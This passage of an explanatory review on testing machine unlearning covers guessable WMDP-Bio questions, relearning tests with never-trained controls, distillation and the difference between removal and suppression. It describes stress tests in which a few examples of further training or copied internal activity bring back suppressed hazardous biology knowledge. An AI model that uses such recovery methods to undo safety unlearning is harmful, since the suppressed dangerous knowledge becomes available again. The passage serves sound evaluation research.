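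Nor does the high score prove that the knowledge is there, because 25% is too low a baseline for the letter test. O'Brien and colleagues gave three large models only the answer options, without the questions, and they still got between 50% and 55% right. All three were correct on 405 questions, where independent guessing would have produced about 20. These are the scores of O'Brien and colleagues' own models once they separated out the 405:

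| Training data | All 1,273 questions | The 405 guessable ones | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The filtered model had learned little or none of the material and still scored well above 25%, even on the harder questions. Its 39.9% matches the Llama model's starting score only by coincidence. When O'Brien and colleagues scored the text of the answers instead of their letters, the filtered models were at chance. A model never trained on the material therefore gives a different baseline for each format. The guessable questions also test some knowledge, since a model that knows biology can often spot the one true statement among four. That would explain why filtering lowered the score on them so much.

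The answer format can even reverse a comparison of unlearning methods. Feng and colleagues adapted the adversarial compression ratio to measure how often a short addition to the prompt could produce the right answer. When the model only had to prefer the right letter over the other three, two unlearning methods each lowered this rate slightly. When it had to write the answer, one method still lowered the rate, but the other raised it above its level before unlearning.

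They recommend that testers report results in several formats and limit how much information a test may inject. They also propose treating a text that still counts as memorized after unlearning as proof that the unlearning failed. This is safe only with a never-trained control, because a compression test can classify text that a model has never seen as memorized, as it did with the basketball player's remark from 2026.

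### Relearning as a savings test

Nelson's participants relearned forgotten word pairs more easily than they learned comparable new ones, which showed that some trace of the old pairs remained. *Relearning* tests apply this idea to models by training an unlearned model a little further and measuring how quickly the old answers return.

Feng and colleagues report that Łucki and colleagues' unlearned model scored 29.9% on WMDP-Bio, down from 64.4% before unlearning. After training on five related examples from outside the forget set, it scored 62.4%. The training recovered 94% of the lost score, or about 414 more correct answers, and five examples can hardly have taught the model that many separate answers.

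However, about ten of the 32.5 recovered points may reflect only a return to ordinary guessing. Before the recovery, the model scored 29.9%, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had never learned the material, scored 39.9%. The models are too different for an exact comparison. Practice with the format seems a less likely explanation for the rest of the recovery. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, scores on the harder questions rose by only about two points, with or without filtering.

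The decisive comparison is again with a never-trained model given the same five examples. These invented results show how much depends on it:

| Unlearned model, before and after | Never-trained model, before and after | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% → 62% | 40% → 41% | Much of the knowledge was still stored |
| 30% → 62% | 40% → 60% | The examples taught the answers or a way to guess them |
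| 30% → 41% | 40% → 41% | The examples repaired damage from unlearning |

To compare how quickly an unlearned model and a retain model relearn, the two models need the same design and the same training data apart from the forget set. The tester has to use identical examples and settings for both and try several learning rates, since one rate may suit one model better. The final scores matter as well as the gains. Dorna and colleagues divide the retain model's gain by the unlearned model's gain and treat a result below one as a sign of unusually fast relearning. If the retain model rises from 0.30 to 0.50 and the unlearned model from 0.10 to 0.50, the result is 0.5, although both reach the same final score.

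O'Brien and colleagues made a comparison close to the ideal. They took a model trained on unfiltered data, suppressed its dangerous knowledge with a method called circuit breaking, and trained it further on ordinary Wikipedia text. The knowledge quickly came back. The same training did not change the scores of models that had been trained on filtered data, so the Wikipedia text did not supply the answers, and the suppressed model must have kept them in its weights. The filtered models also resisted much more direct training, of up to 10,000 updates on some 300 million tokens of relevant papers.

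Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran an even stricter test in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model and a newly initialized one to imitate the English-only model's outputs almost perfectly in both languages. All three now behaved nearly alike, so prompting could hardly have told them apart. But when Lee and colleagues trained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. They found similar results when they used multiplication and division instead of Korean.

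Matching the retain model's answers is therefore not enough to show that the weights match. The language experiment by Lee and colleagues used models with 100 million weights and concerned knowledge of Korean, which is a broad skill, unlike storing one person's phone number. A single phone number might leave a saving too small to measure.

Relearning is not always faster after unlearning. *UNO* (2025) made image generators forget a category and then trained them on 20 examples of it. The unlearned models produced less of the forgotten category than the retrained control did for handwritten digits, but more for celebrity faces. Without the control, both results would have looked like some recovery.

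Relearning also depends on the format of the examples. Feng and colleagues found that models usually needed fewer examples when these had the same format as the text used for unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that examples about other people, in the same format as the forgotten ones, brought answers back, while examples about the same people in a different format did not. This suggests that unlearning had blocked answers to one kind of question more than it had removed facts about a person. But the case of the invented authors shows that a shared format can also help a model guess, so the test also has to be run on a never-trained model.

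### Testing the tests

Researchers can also use models that were never trained on the facts to check which measures are reliable. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on facts about a group of TOFU authors and 30 on similar text without those facts, then tested how well each measure separated the two groups. The middle column gives that separation as an AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The last column gives their relearning ratio, capped at 1, for models that had seemed to forget the facts.

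| Measure | Separates the two groups | Holds up under relearning |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a text the model completes from a partial start (extraction strength) | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Preference for true answers over false ones (truth ratio) | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Loss, as in membership inference | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Word overlap with the expected answer | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |

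No measure did best at both. Models that had the knowledge and models that did not often got similar word-overlap scores, which fits the case of the English-language author. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends the method to models that process images and again finds that the measures differ in their strengths.

Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one (a retain model) can mislead when the tester uses too few questions. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), researchers taught models made-up facts and then produced 820 unlearned versions. Versions that still held the facts could score well when judged by how closely they matched a retrained model on the questions used in training. Testing with rewordings that weren't used in training makes this less likely.

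Some tests examine the model's internal activity instead. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that testers should compare this activity, as well as the model's outputs, with that of a retrained model. But tests of internal activity can also inject information. *Representational Inertia* (2026) describes copying internal activity from an original model into unlearned ones, which brought back the answers. When the two models were given the answer options in different orders, the unlearned model gave the letter that was correct in the original model's order, so the answer had come from the copied activity.

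The same study then tested whether simple classifiers could identify the correct letter from each model's own activity, without help from the original model. They did so 67% of the time for the original model and 33%, 32% and 53% of the time for three unlearned ones. The study concludes that some knowledge remained and that the amount depended on the unlearning method. The two lowest figures are only modestly above the 25% expected by chance, and a never-trained model might reach them by exploiting patterns in the options.

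### What removal can mean

Even a perfect match with a retrained model may not give people what they expect from removal. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *removal*, which takes away the influence of chosen training data, from *suppression*, which makes certain outputs less likely. Neither guarantees the other, because a suppressed phone number may still be in the weights, and a model retrained without the number may still produce it from general patterns in phone numbers.

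One example is CommonCanvas, an image generator whose creators trained it only on openly licensed pictures. The training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but the model can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because the data included photographs people had taken and shared at places such as Disney World. The removal was complete when judged by the list of excluded images, but not by what Disney would presumably want.

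The retain model's usefulness as a reference depends on what the forget set includes. As with counterfactual memorization, overlooked copies make the comparison unreliable. An unlearned model could match the retain model exactly because both learned Marta Lindqvist's phone number from a colleague's reply that quoted it. But deleting every email that mentions her would also remove much information about other people. Bogen and colleagues therefore put the term "gold standard" in quotation marks when they discuss retraining.

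Information in the prompt can also undo a removal. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model retrained without one person's records but with those of many similar people. When a user enters that person's address and other details, the model correctly infers something about their health. O'Brien and colleagues saw the general effect in filtered models, which did well on biology questions when given a passage containing the answer, although they had never learned the material. This is information injection, but a developer who has promised that users can't get such answers still has to prevent it.

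The kind of removal that matters depends on the complaint. If a company used Marta's emails without permission, she may want them out of the training data regardless of what the model can still infer. Retraining without them resolves that complaint, but no prompt test can show that it happened. If strangers keep phoning her, she needs the model to stop giving out her number, and a filter on its outputs may be enough, though the filter may have to keep a copy of the number to recognize it. A filter does not protect published weights, so a developer who releases them would also have to show that a little further training does not bring the number back.
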